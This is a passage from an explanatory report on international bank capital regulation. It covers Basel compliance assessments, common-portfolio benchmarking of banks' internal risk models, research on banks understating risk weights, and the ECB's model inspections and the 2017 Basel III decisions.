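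The main problem in the US rules was their treatment of securitised products. The Basel rules relied on credit ratings, but after the crisis Congress had barred regulators from using them in their rules. The method US regulators used instead could require less capital than the Basel rules did.

The EU kept its main exceptions. It left the exemption for derivatives in place and in 2019 extended the small-business discount to larger loans. The IMF found in 2025 that the EU still had not corrected its earlier departures and had added new ones. EU lawmakers had chosen the exemption and the discount deliberately, to spare businesses the cost of hedging and to keep credit cheap for small companies, so they learned little from a bad grade.

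The Basel Committee has prepared a new round of assessments for the final Basel III rules, and it will cover every member. The assessment of risk-weighted assets has eight graded parts, including internal models for trading, the internal ratings-based approach and the output floor. A country that has not published all its final rules by 1 January 2028 will automatically be rated non-compliant until it does, so it cannot avoid a bad grade by never finishing them. The deadline matters for the United States, whose rules were still a proposal in the spring of 2026.

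### Publication as a sanction

The reviewers in both programmes come from authorities that will be reviewed themselves. They may go easy on a country whose officials could later review theirs, and they may share its supervisors' assumptions. But banks from the reviewers' home countries compete with that country's banks, which gives the reviewers a reason to expose lenient rules. The EU's grade in 2014 shows that the Committee was willing to embarrass some of its most powerful members.

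A more serious limit is that the RCAP grades only the written rules, so a country's grade does not fall if its supervisor approves bad models under good rules. A country can also copy a Basel rule exactly and still be poorly protected if the rule is too weak.

The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to have enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Basel Committee had graded the Swiss version of the rule compliant. The FSB's review of Switzerland records that Credit Suisse's capital and liquidity ratios always exceeded the requirements, and that its liquidity coverage ratio averaged about 153% from the start of 2023 until mid-March. Customers then withdrew their money much faster than the standard assumed, and the bank did not have enough available liquidity.

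Publication can still be effective, partly because it prompts countries to act before the report comes out. The changes they make before the cut-off date remove departures that would otherwise have lowered their grades. Good grades can therefore be a sign that the threat of publication worked. The Committee does not have to rely on a promise to act later, since countries must complete their changes before the cut-off date.

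A published review can also support a supervisor that is short of staff or powers and may find it awkward to complain about its own government. The press can spread the findings further, as when the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported the FSB's warning about Swiss auditors paid by the banks they check. A host supervisor can use the review when deciding how far to rely on the home supervisor's approval of a model.

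The record suggests that publicity works best on gaps that nobody in the country particularly wants to defend, such as an omission in a long technical rulebook. It has done much less where a government deliberately departed from the standard, as in the EU, or where the remedy required money and new laws, as in Switzerland. It may also work less well as the crisis recedes. In March 2026 the FSB (2026) announced that it would examine why the G20 reforms were being carried out more slowly and look for more effective ways to promote them.

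## Giving many banks the same portfolio to measure

Two banks can follow identical rules and still report very different risk figures. One may own riskier assets than the other, or its model may produce higher figures for the same assets. RCAP grades can't show which explanation is right, because they cover only written rules. When the Basel Committee compared large banks' public reports, it found that they disclosed too little to show how much of the variation in reported trading risk reflected actual differences in risk.

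The Committee therefore went back to the method of its 1994 test. It gave many banks the same hypothetical portfolios, asked each bank to run its own models on them, and compared the results. Because the banks all measured the same portfolios, any spread in the results had to come from the models, from supervisors' decisions, or from mistakes in entering the positions.

### The trading exercises of 2013

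The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (January 2013) covers 15 internationally active banks, which measured 26 portfolios of mostly simple positions in shares, interest rates, currencies, commodities and credit.

A second phase followed in June, with 17 banks from nine jurisdictions and more complex products. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) gives the capital each bank would have needed for two large combined portfolios. One contained only the simpler positions, and the other everything except correlation trades, a type of securitised product the Committee tested separately. The table shows the results with the multipliers supervisors had set, and again with every multiplier at the minimum of 3.

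| Portfolio | Multipliers | Lowest | Highest | Average | Standard deviation ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler positions | Actual | €8.6 million | €18.5 million | €13.2 million | 24% |
| Simpler positions | All 3 | €8.0 million | €18.5 million | €12.3 million | 26% |
| All positions | Actual | €6.3 million | €19.7 million | €14.3 million | 26% |
| All positions | All 3 | €6.3 million | €19.7 million | €13.4 million | 30% |

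For the wider portfolio, one bank would have needed three times as much capital as another against exactly the same positions.

Some of the variation came from choices that the rules allowed. Banks used different lengths of price history and combined general market risk with the risk of individual issuers in different ways. When the Committee recalculated VaR with the same data period, scaling to ten days and way of picking the percentile, the variation fell by about a third. The rest came from differences in the profits and losses that the banks' systems had calculated for the portfolios on past days.

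Banks also disagreed about how much diversification reduces risk. On the wider portfolio, VaR and stressed VaR for the combined positions were between 60% and 87% lower than the sum of the separate figures. If the separate figures added up to €100 million at two banks at opposite ends of that range, one would report €40 million for the whole portfolio and the other €13 million.

Ten of the banks also measured seven portfolios of correlation trades. Their results from the comprehensive risk measure, the model that had produced JPMorgan's $6.3 billion warning, varied more than the VaR results. But the "standardised" charge that served as a floor under that model varied the most. All ten banks had calculated this charge with a formula that used their own estimates of default and loss, the same kind of estimates the model used, so the floor could not make their figures more comparable.

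An international team of supervisors visited six of the 17 banks to ask about their models, usually with someone from the home supervisor present. The visits gave foreign supervisors a rare chance to question a bank directly about a model they had no power to approve.

### What supervisors added to the spread

Supervisors' decisions explained a good part of the variation in the first phase. Multipliers ranged from 3 to 5.5, and setting them all to 3 cut the standard deviation from 31% of the average to 23%. The Basel Committee therefore attributed about a quarter of the variation to multipliers. Other decisions also mattered, such as a country's refusal to let its banks count any diversification between types of risk.

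A few months later the highest VaR multiplier was 4.2, and the effect had disappeared. As the table shows, setting all the multipliers to 3 slightly increased the relative spread. Supervisors had apparently raised multipliers mostly at banks whose models gave lower figures, which brought those banks closer to the others. But the bank with the lowest figure for the wider portfolio had the minimum multiplier of 3.

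Variation of this kind is not necessarily a fault. If a supervisor distrusts a model and raises its multiplier, the bank's figure may move further from the average but reflect its risk more accurately. Supervisors usually don't disclose what they have done to an individual bank, so an investor who sees a high capital requirement cannot tell whether the bank has a cautious model or a poor one that its supervisor has penalised.

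### Loans and derivatives

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) applied the idea to loans. It used supervisory data from more than 100 major banks, and 32 of them also gave estimates for the same set of governments, banks and companies. Most of the variation in average risk weights came from differences in the banks' assets, as the rules intend, but a material part came from the practices of banks and supervisors.

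The 32 banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk but disagreed on the level of risk, which determines capital requirements. Their estimates varied least for companies and most for governments, which rarely default.

The Committee estimated that these differences could move the capital ratio of an outlier by as much as two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of capital, and typical estimates would give it €100 billion of risk-weighted assets:

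| Bank's estimates | Reported capital ratio | Risk-weighted assets | Minimum capital at 8% | Capital to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually low | 12% | €83 billion | €6.7 billion | €3.3 billion |
| Typical | 10% | €100 billion | €8.0 billion | €2.0 billion |
| Unusually high | 8% | €125 billion | €10.0 billion | None |

With the same loans and capital, the bank could appear comfortably above the minimum or right at it. Most banks were within a narrower range.

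This design works less well for mortgages and loans to small firms, because two banks in different countries seldom lend to the same household or shop. The Basel Committee's next study, *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016), instead compared 35 banks' estimates with what had happened to their own retail and small-business borrowers. Averaged across the banks, estimated probabilities of default were reasonably close to actual default rates. The match was weaker for the other estimates, such as loss given default, and much weaker at individual banks, partly because of local conditions.

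The same study looked at how 37 banks estimated exposure at default. Some of the estimates had no empirical support, and some banks had used data on one type of loan to justify estimates for an unrelated type. Supervisors could act on these findings without knowing the correct figure, since an unsupported estimate is a problem whether it is too high or too low.

Between the two loan studies, the Committee tested models of derivatives exposure. If the other party to a derivative fails, the bank loses whatever that party owes it, an amount that changes with market prices. According to Regulation Tomorrow, 19 banks from 10 jurisdictions took part at the end of 2014. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2015) describes the spread in results as considerable and similar to that for trading risk. The spread was generally wider in models of the losses a bank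 would suffer if the other party's credit merely weakened. Banks' modelling choices and supervisors' practices both contributed.

### The European Union's yearly comparison

The Basel exercises were occasional, and banks volunteered for the trading ones. EU law requires a comparison every year. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks from 13 countries, which is every EU banking group with an approved trading model. The banks measured 105 instruments, which the EBA combined into 168 portfolios.

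The banks first report a price for each instrument so that the supervisor can check whether they have understood it, since a bank that enters the wrong bond will also get the wrong risk. If a price falls outside the middle half of the answers, the supervisor investigates and can ask the bank to resubmit it. Some banks still leave accrued interest out of bond prices, despite repeated instructions to include it.

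The banks then calculate the risk of each portfolio over two weeks. The EBA calculates the standard deviation of the results without the most extreme values, and flags any result at least two standard deviations from the median as an outlier. It also makes some checks that do not depend on other banks' results. Stressed VaR should normally be higher than ordinary VaR, so a bank that reports the opposite may have made an error. Banks that use historical simulation also send a year of daily profits and losses for each portfolio, and the EBA uses these to calculate VaR itself.

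The flag only starts an inquiry. Under Article 78 of the Capital Requirements Directive (*Supervisory benchmarking of internal approaches for calculating own funds requirements*), the supervisor must investigate why a bank differs significantly from most of its peers. It must take corrective action if the bank's approach clearly underestimates the capital it needs and real differences in risk do not explain the gap, but it has wide discretion in deciding whether an underestimate is clear.

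Supervisors reported on 39 banks for the 2025 exercise. They found 25 consistent with the benchmarks and considered the deviations at another 12 justified. One bank had an unjustified underestimate and one an unjustified overestimate, and the supervisors gave both cases low priority. The most common explanation for possible underestimates was a difference in methodology, which explains why a bank's figure is low without showing that its methodology is sound.

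### Whether the spread has narrowed

The EBA measures the spread with the interquartile dispersion:

*dispersion = (upper quartile − lower quartile) ÷ (upper quartile + lower quartile)*

A quarter of the banks report figures below the lower quartile and another quarter above the upper one. If the quartiles are €8.6 million and €11.4 million, the dispersion is their difference divided by their sum, 2.8 ÷ 20, or 14%. The table shows the averages across portfolios. The incremental risk charge is the post-crisis charge for defaults and rating changes.

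| Measure | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 | Upper quartile ÷ lower quartile at the 2025 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 18% | 27% | 14% | 1.3 |
| Stressed VaR | 29% | 31% | 27% | 1.7 |
| Incremental risk charge | 49% | 43% | 43% | 2.5 |

The VaR figures have clearly converged. For currency portfolios, dispersion fell from 41% in 2017 to 11% in 2025. But dispersion in stressed VaR, which often accounts for more of the capital requirement, rose from 21% in 2024 to 27%. Dispersion in the incremental risk charge has barely changed since 2021.

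Better models only partly explain the fall in VaR dispersion. The EBA simplified the portfolios in 2019 and has clarified its instructions several times since. *EBA 2024 reports* (2025), by the law firm A&O Shearman, also attributes the improvement in the previous exercise to better data and the banks' knowledge of the portfolios. The EBA linked the 2021 jump in dispersion to pandemic turbulence and thinks calmer markets have helped since. Banks' figures may therefore diverge again in the next crisis, when supervisors most need to rely on them.

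The measure also makes the spread look smaller. It ignores how far the top and bottom quarters of results are from the rest, and the EBA removes outliers before calculating it. If one bank halved its VaR, the published dispersion might not change.

As in the second Basel exercise, supervisors' multipliers had little effect on the spread. Thirty-one of the 43 banks had a multiplier above 3, and the highest was 5.63. The average dispersion of the implied capital was about 21% with the actual multipliers and 19% with a multiplier of 3 for every bank. Banks' results differ even under the standardised approach, because banks have to calculate its inputs themselves. The EBA (2026) puts the dispersion of that approach's main component at 8%.

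For loans, the EBA compares banks' average estimates for their own borrowers in each category, so some of the variation reflects real differences in risk. The EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) shows that estimates of the probability of default have moved closer together. For corporate loans, the gap between banks near the top and bottom of the range fell from about 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The middle half of the banks stayed about as far apart, so the change came mainly from the extremes. Estimates of loss given default show no clear trend.

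The EBA also grouped banks by their average default rates over ten years. Banks with more defaults generally had higher estimates, but the groups' estimates overlapped so much that past defaults could not explain all the differences. In several categories, supervisors judged about 10–13% of the estimates to be too low without justification. The share they judged to be too high without justification rarely exceeded 5%. The comparison cannot show whether banks deliberately set the low estimates too low.

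Supervisors made limited use of the loan results. When they were asked how they had used the results to find new underestimates, 49% of responses were "not used". The EBA explains that in many cases supervisors already knew of the problem and were dealing with it. A yearly comparison adds little in such cases, though it could still help a supervisor that has missed a problem.

### Consistency and accuracy

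Comparing banks' figures cannot show which bank is right. Suppose the correct VaR for a portfolio is €20 million. Nine banks report about €10 million because they all use data from the same calm years, and the tenth reports €20 million. The EBA's method would flag the tenth bank as the outlier and exclude its figure from the benchmark. The law would not force that bank to lower its figure, but it could do so to hold less capital and cite its peers as justification.

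Something like this happened in 2007, when losses exceeded VaR far too often at all five of the large US banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied. Comparing those banks with one another could not have revealed a weakness they shared. The Basel Committee did not try to judge whether the banks' modelling choices were correct, or how much variation would be acceptable. It considers some diversity desirable, because banks that all used the same model could make the financial system less stable. A supervisor that pushed every outlier towards the median would reduce that diversity.

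Checks against actual results, such as backtests and the 2016 study of loans, are better evidence of accuracy, but they take longer. Testing banks on a common portfolio produces results within months and can expose a bank whose figure is far too low well before the losses occur. It is most useful for deciding which models to inspect first.

Banks also know that they are being compared. They receive the portfolios in advance, see many of the same positions from year to year, and can correct their submissions after a supervisor queries them. A bank could take more care over the test than over its daily figures, or adjust its treatment of a familiar instrument to match its peers. Readers cannot tell from the published results how often banks do either.

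The test portfolios also do not closely resemble what banks own. A real trading book may contain thousands of instruments, and a specialised bank may hold few of the instruments in the test. In the 2013 exercise, the floor for correlation trades applied in only 4 of 68 test results, but four of the ten banks said it applied to their real positions.

The choice of stress period causes a similar problem, because the rules tie it to the bank's own portfolio rather than the test portfolio. Among the 22 banks in the EBA exercise that used 2008–2009 as their stress period, the dispersion of stressed VaR for currencies was 11%, compared with 26% for all the banks. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from the different stress periods that banks used when following the rules.

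The Basel Committee has not published a new study of banks' results since 2016. According to its *RCAP Thematic assessments*, members must first fully implement the final reforms, which change how banks calculate risk-weighted assets. The EBA has also dropped data collection from trading models for 2026. It expects most banks that now use such models to move to the standardised approach when the new trading rules take effect, so it is concentrating on that approach.

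## Whether banks shade their own risk figures

A comparison between banks can show that an estimate is unusually low, but not why. The bank may have made an honest mistake, or it may have shaded the figure by favouring whichever defensible method gave a lower result. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, a loan officer can leave a worrying conversation with a borrower out of the rating, or an analyst can choose a data period that contains no recession.

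Outsiders rarely see a bank decide to shade its risk figures, so researchers look for the effects. If banks shade their figures, the figures should be too low on average compared with later defaults or losses, and the gap should be largest where the bank gains most from a low figure. Honest mistakes can also make figures too low on average, for example after several good years, but there is no obvious reason why those mistakes should be worse at banks that are short of capital.

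### The same borrower under two sets of rules

Germany's move to Basel II was close to an experiment. Of 1,603 banks, 45 large ones applied to use their own models for loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time over several years, so the same bank had some loans under its models and others still on the standardised approach. The bank reported a probability of default (PD) for both, but the PD affected its capital requirement only for the loans under its models.

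*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared the two groups from 2008 to 2012, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million.

| Average for the 45 banks | Loans under models | Loans on the standardised approach |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks estimated that loans whose capital requirements depended on their internal models were safer than other loans, but those loans defaulted more often. The banks slightly overestimated the risk of loans when their estimates had no effect on capital.

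These averages cover different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had a loan of each kind, each from a different bank. A PD describes the company, not the terms of the loan, so both banks should have produced similar figures. For the same company in the same year, the PD was 22–29% lower when it was used to set the bank's capital requirement. Correcting the median estimate of 0.38% for this gap would raise the capital requirement by roughly 12.5–17.5%.

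The gap between estimated and actual defaults was widest for the borrowers that banks rated safest. Banks also have the most to gain from low estimates for these borrowers, because a small cut in the estimated probability of default (PD) greatly reduces the capital a bank must hold. The table divides the loans covered by the models into four equal groups by estimated PD.

| Loans under models | Actual default rate ÷ estimated PD | Capital per €100 of unsecured loans, from estimated PD | The same, from actual default rate |
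|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest PDs | Almost 10 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| Second group | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| Third group | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Highest PDs | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, or 76% more, for the unsecured part of these loans. That figure is probably somewhat too high. Random errors would produce part of the pattern, because any list of the lowest estimates includes many that are too low by chance. The default rates also come from five years that began with a financial crisis. But random errors cannot explain why defaults exceeded the estimates in all four groups.

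Interest rates suggest that somebody in the banks knew the models understated risk. Banks charged more for loans assessed with internal models than for other loans, even to the same company in the same year, though a lender that thought a loan safer would normally charge less. However, Behn and colleagues could work out interest rates for only about 4% of their observations, and a high rate can reflect a borrower's weak bargaining position as well as its risk.

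The comparison's most important assumption is that the portfolios approved early did not differ from the others in some way that made their estimates too low. A bank could have sought early approval for the portfolios with its most optimistic models. Behn and colleagues think this was difficult, because supervisors examined each model before approving it. The approved models were in fact better at predicting which borrowers would default, even though they underestimated the overall level of defaults.

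### Banks with little capital to spare

A bank close to its minimum capital requirement gains more from a low risk figure than one with plenty of capital. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) uses this difference to study large US loans that several banks make jointly. Regulators collect each bank's estimate of the same borrower's probability of default at the same time. The data cover 15 banks and about 7,600 borrowers from 2010 to 2013.

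For each loan, Plosser and Santos compared each bank's estimate of the probability of default (PD) with the median estimate among the banks that reported one. Some banks consistently reported low PDs and others high ones, with averages ranging from 25% below the median to 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with a PD 0.07 percentage points lower, and across whole portfolios the gap between weakly and strongly capitalised banks reached about one percentage point. Cutting a PD from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers the risk weight of a typical loan in the sample from about 90% to 75%.

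Plosser and Santos found that banks with lower PD estimates tended to have lower capital ratios, even though a low PD reduces risk-weighted assets and so raises the ratio. The relation held when they compared each bank with itself over time, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because weakly capitalised banks are run by people who are more optimistic about risk. It was even stronger for banks that had just arranged a loan. Those banks earn fees and keep a customer by taking part, whatever they think of the risk, so the relation is unlikely to arise only because weakly capitalised banks kept the loans they considered safest.

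The study's main limitation is that Plosser and Santos compared each bank's PDs with other banks' estimates rather than with actual defaults, so the low estimates could have been right and the others too cautious. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period in which their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements, so a low PD could help them only later. Not every result fits the theory. Estimates of loss given default (LGD) were unrelated to a bank's capital, although halving LGD reduces required capital more than halving PD does. When Plosser and Santos separated American from foreign banks, one of their two measures of capital was significantly related to PD only at the foreign banks.

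Trading models can be checked without relying on other banks' estimates. A correct model should have the same rate of exceptions whether the bank is strong or weak and whether its positions are risky or safe. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines quarterly exceptions at 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. When a bank started a quarter with an equity ratio one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter; the average was 0.54. The paper estimates that such a bank was understating its VaR by about 20%.

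Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter, so neither a permanently poor model nor a general panic explains the result. They had to assume that a bank's model does not get worse when its capital falls, which is doubtful. Unforeseen losses reduce a bank's capital, and the model that underestimated the risk may keep underestimating it for months. They reply that banks update their models frequently, but O'Brien and Szerszen found that VaR at five large US banks rose only slowly until late 2008.

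To get around this problem, Begley and colleagues used the backtest's zones. A bank that already has several exceptions can expect the amber zone's extra scrutiny anyway, so it has less reason to be careful than a bank that could still stay in the green zone. Banks with four to eight exceptions in the past three quarters averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, while those with three or fewer averaged 0.28. This is weak support, because the amber group had only 24 quarterly observations and a failing model produces exceptions in clusters whether or not the bank is honest.

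The same data are also evidence that banks do not generally understate their risk. From 2002 to 2006 the banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter, when correct models would have averaged 0.63, so their VaR was too high and raised their capital requirements. The average rose to 1.52 in 2007–2009 and then fell to 0.15.

Later work suggests that a weak bank can lower its VaR without falsifying anything, through its choice of modelling method. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported trading risk differs systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data a bank uses. Banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative methods.

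### Innocent explanations

A model that learns from past data will usually predict too few defaults as a recession begins and too many during the recovery. The German data cover both periods. In every year, the estimated probabilities of default for loans under the model-based approach were below the actual default rate, while those for loans under the standardised approach were above it, as one would expect in a recovery. The economic cycle therefore does not explain the difference between the two groups.

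Better information can also justify a low estimate. A bank that has known a company for 20 years may have good reason to rate it higher than other lenders do. When lenders assign different probabilities of default to the same American loan, *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links the differences to the lenders' credit models and private information as well as to their incentives. Europe Economics, a consultancy working for a banking industry association, cites a Basel Committee estimate that 75% of the variation in credit risk weights reflects real differences in risk. But that estimate concerns differences between banks, so it would not change if every bank understated its risk by the same proportion.

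Changes in lending are a more serious alternative explanation. Suppose a company's true probability of default is 1%, and three banks honestly estimate it at 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%. The most optimistic bank offers the cheapest loan and wins the business, so the register records 0.5%. The three estimates are right on average, but the one that sets the capital requirement is half the true figure. Economists call this the winner's curse.

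Some of the German evidence fits this explanation well. Banks did not significantly lower the PDs of existing borrowers when their loans came under models. However, by 2010, PDs on loans made in the year after the reform were about one percentage point further below actual default rates than PDs on loans made the year before. Behn and colleagues found no such change among loans still on the standardised approach. But a bank that won a loan by underestimating its risk should also have charged a low interest rate, and these banks charged higher rates. Loan officers may instead have left unfavourable impressions of new borrowers out of the ratings. In either case, the bank ended up with too little capital for the risk.

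### Strict and lenient supervisors

If banks shade their figures when they can get away with it, they should do so less under a strict supervisor. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, tested this with 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. They tracked the ratio of each bank's risk-weighted assets to its total assets before and after the supervisor approved the bank's loan models.

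The ratio fell by 0.029 after approval, allowing for the bank's size, its volume of loans and the state of the economy. For a bank with €100 billion of assets, this would cut risk-weighted assets by €2.9 billion and the minimum capital requirement by €232 million. At the average bank in the sample, the fall was equivalent to raising the capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points.

Such a fall would be likely even if every bank were honest. Regulators set the formula so that banks with models would need slightly less capital on average, to reward them for the expense of building the models. Banks also choose whether to apply to use models, and VoxEU notes that they are likely to apply only if they expect a substantial benefit.

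The differences among banks and among countries are better evidence. The fall was larger at weakly capitalised banks, in countries with a weak legal framework for supervision, and where one supervisor oversaw many banks with models. It was smaller where supervisory scrutiny was high. Mariathasan and Merrouche also found that weakly capitalised banks did not have systematically worse models, which makes honest error a less likely reason for their larger reductions. These banks raised their dividends more after approval than other banks did, although they had the least capital to spare.

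This comparison is reliable only if strictly and leniently supervised countries are otherwise alike. Countries with weak supervision may also have had different property markets, or banks whose loans gained more from the new formula. Mariathasan and Merrouche accounted for the types of loan each bank made, but a few broad categories cannot capture every difference.

Leniency can also affect the capital side of the capital ratio. In 2011 the EBA told large European banks to raise their capital ratios. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues found that banks increased their reported capital by changing the adjustments that turn accounting equity into regulatory capital, without a matching increase in equity or reduction in risk. The extent varied greatly between countries, which suggests that some national authorities were being lenient with their own banks.

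It is harder to say whether stricter supervision has since reduced the shading. The data in all four main studies end by 2013, before the ECB began supervising the largest euro-area banks. The later papers on modelling choices and lenders' disagreements explain how estimates differ but do not measure the effect of a change in supervision. In the EBA's 2025 comparison, supervisors still found more estimates that were unjustifiably low than unjustifiably high in several loan categories, but one year's count cannot show whether the problem has shrunk.

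Closer scrutiny may also lead banks to build fewer models, if they expect their supervisor to see every one and act on the most alarming. A bank might then never develop a model like the one whose results were a warning to JPMorgan.

### When understatement is larger

Across the four studies, low risk figures are most consistently associated with a shortage of capital. In Germany, by contrast, estimated probabilities of default were higher than actual default rates among loans from banks with capital ratios above 16.7%.

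Understatement was also smaller where outsiders could check the figure. Plosser and Santos found a weaker link between capital and PD for publicly traded borrowers, which publish more about themselves and usually have a credit rating. Behn and colleagues found less understatement among the very few German companies in their data that had an external rating. The banks' reluctance to change existing PDs is consistent with this, since a sudden drop across a portfolio would have attracted the supervisor's attention.

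Banks tended to understate risk more when they had more freedom over their estimates. German banks on the advanced version of the internal ratings-based approach, which lets them estimate loss given default (LGD) as well as probability of default (PD), had lower risk weights but higher losses than those on the foundation version. Their PD estimates were not consistently less accurate, so they may have found it easier to understate LGD. This is hard to reconcile with the American finding that LGD had no relation to capital.

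Researchers also disagree about which borrowers' risk banks understate most. Behn and colleagues found the largest gaps for the safest companies, while Plosser and Santos found that weak banks understated risk most for the riskiest. Both explain their result by the shape of the capital formula, and because the same formula is used to explain opposite findings, it is less convincing as evidence of motive. Part of the conflict comes from how they measured the gap. If a bank understates every default probability by a quarter, a 0.2% probability falls by 0.05 percentage points and a 4% probability falls by 1 point, so the gap in percentage points is larger for the risky borrower even though the proportion is the same.

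The amount at stake also matters. The link between low capital and exceptions appeared mainly at banks with large trading businesses, and German banks that depended more on lending reported lower probabilities of default (PDs) for the same company. Size alone did not have this effect, since the larger German banks with models reported higher PDs than the smaller ones.

Supervisors had approved most of these models or were testing them for approval, so supervision did not prevent the understatement. Testing the models against actual results is slow to expose errors of this size. If daily results follow a bell curve, a VaR that is 20% too low produces only about two exceptions in a quarter.

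A bank that reports a low risk figure saves capital immediately and faces any penalty later, and this delay matters most in a crisis. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, an equity ratio one standard deviation lower was associated with 4.35 more exceptions, compared with about one more in other quarters.

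## Inspections, floors and the retreat from models, 2016 to 2026

In 2014 the ECB inherited the models that national authorities had approved for the euro area's largest banks. It launched a review of them early in 2016 and began inspections in 2017. Meanwhile, the Basel Committee was deciding whether, and how far, banks should be allowed to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements.

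### The ECB's inspections

Inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), these banks were nearly all the large euro-area banks with an approved model. The teams could examine almost every trading model, but there were too many loan models to examine them all, so the ECB picked those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst.

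The teams recorded more than 5,800 findings and rated about 30% of them as having a high or very high impact.

| Type of model | Investigations | Share with at least one severe finding |
|---|---|---|
| Retail and small-business loans | 85 | 67% on probability of default (PD), 95% on loss given default (LGD) |
| Loans to larger companies and banks | 76 | 96% on PD and LGD |
| Trading | 31 | About 60% on the methods for VaR and stressed VaR |
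| Exposure to derivatives counterparties | 8 | 60% on validation and governance |

Some banks made simple mistakes in calculating their average default rates. Suppose a growing bank had 500 borrowers in the first year of its records and 2,400 in the seventh, while its yearly default rate fell from 5.0% to 2.3%. Under the rules, it must average the seven yearly rates, which gives 3.1%. In several investigations, the bank had instead divided all its defaults by all its borrowers. In this example, that gives 2.7%, because the years with lower default rates had more borrowers. Other banks counted customers who had no loan or credit line and were therefore less likely to default. The choice of years could matter even more. In one of the ECB's invented examples, the average default rate is 1.6% over 13 years that include a crisis and 0.8% over the last five.

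The ECB then issued 253 decisions, and 74% of them restricted or modified a model until the bank had fixed it. If a bank had too little data to support its LGD estimates, for example, the ECB often required it to use values no lower than those regulators set in the foundation version of the internal ratings-based approach. The ECB estimated that these limits, together with the model changes it approved, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the inspected models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, that is €22 billion of capital. The banks' common equity ratios fell by 0.71 percentage points on average, but the median fall was only 0.51, so a few banks had much larger falls.

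The review was expensive, though no total cost has been published. The ECB (2017) put the cost of its supervision that year at €425 million, about 10% more than in 2016, and attributed the increase mainly to the review. GlobalCapital's *TRIM*, an opinion article, put the review's share of the 2017 budget at 15%, which would be about €64 million. That figure excludes the banks' own spending, and national supervisors supplied the staff for most of the investigations.

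### Whether the earlier approvals were too easy

Some of the €275 billion increase came from model changes that banks had proposed themselves, although Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) presented the total as risk that banks had failed to report. Some findings arose because national supervisors had read the same rule differently, or because the rule had been unclear, so a bank could have followed its supervisor's instructions and still received a finding. Because the total came largely from restrictions meant to correct underestimates, it cannot show how often the models had overestimated risk.

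The trading models show more clearly how uneven the old supervision had been. The ECB reset the VaR multipliers of 30 banks using the same method. It raised half of them, by about 0.5 on average, but lowered those of eight banks, which suggests that some national supervisors had been stricter than the ECB thought necessary.

Even so, supervisors had approved all these models, and nearly every investigation of the loan models found severe faults. Some, such as errors in averaging default rates, could be found without a specialist. Most likely, many approvals were given too easily, or at least nobody looked closely again afterwards, and a well-staffed inspection that could compare banks across borders could find what the first review had missed. But the inspectors mostly checked whether models followed the rules, so a model that passed may still be wrong about the next recession.

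The effort would also be hard to repeat. Even before the review began, supervisors had too few inspectors for the ordinary flow of model changes, and they completed the review by hiring consultants and borrowing staff from other inspections. Consulting firms may also work for banks, so the contracts required separate teams and a waiting period before related work. The repairs the ECB ordered then gave it more model changes to examine.

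Some banks improved their models, withdrew applications they realised would fail, or asked to go back to simpler methods before an inspector arrived. The 12% figure leaves out most of these effects.

### The decisions of 2017

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to stop banks from using models for loans to large companies and other banks, and to set a floor under the results of the remaining models. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* objected that supervisors could already reject models they did not trust, and that the leverage ratio already limited the damage from low risk weights. A high floor would also leave banks little reason to pay for models. Estimates of the floor ranged from 60% to 90% of the standardised figure.

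The Committee settled the matter in December 2017, in the last part of Basel III. It abolished models for operational risk, such as losses from fraud or lawsuits. The largest of these losses are so rare, and so different from one another, that a bank's own records say very little about the worst year in a thousand. Banks now start from a measure of their income, the business indicator. The requirement is 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of the rest. The result is then multiplied by a factor based on past losses:

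*factor = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average yearly loss ÷ income-based requirement)^0.8)*

A bank with a business indicator of €5 billion has an income-based requirement of €720 million. If its losses have averaged €48 million a year over the past ten years, the factor is 1 and the requirement stays at €720 million. If they have averaged €96 million, the factor is 1.24 and the requirement rises to €894 million. A jurisdiction may set the factor to 1 for all its banks, as the European Union has done, and a bank with large past losses then needs no more capital than a bank of the same size with small ones.

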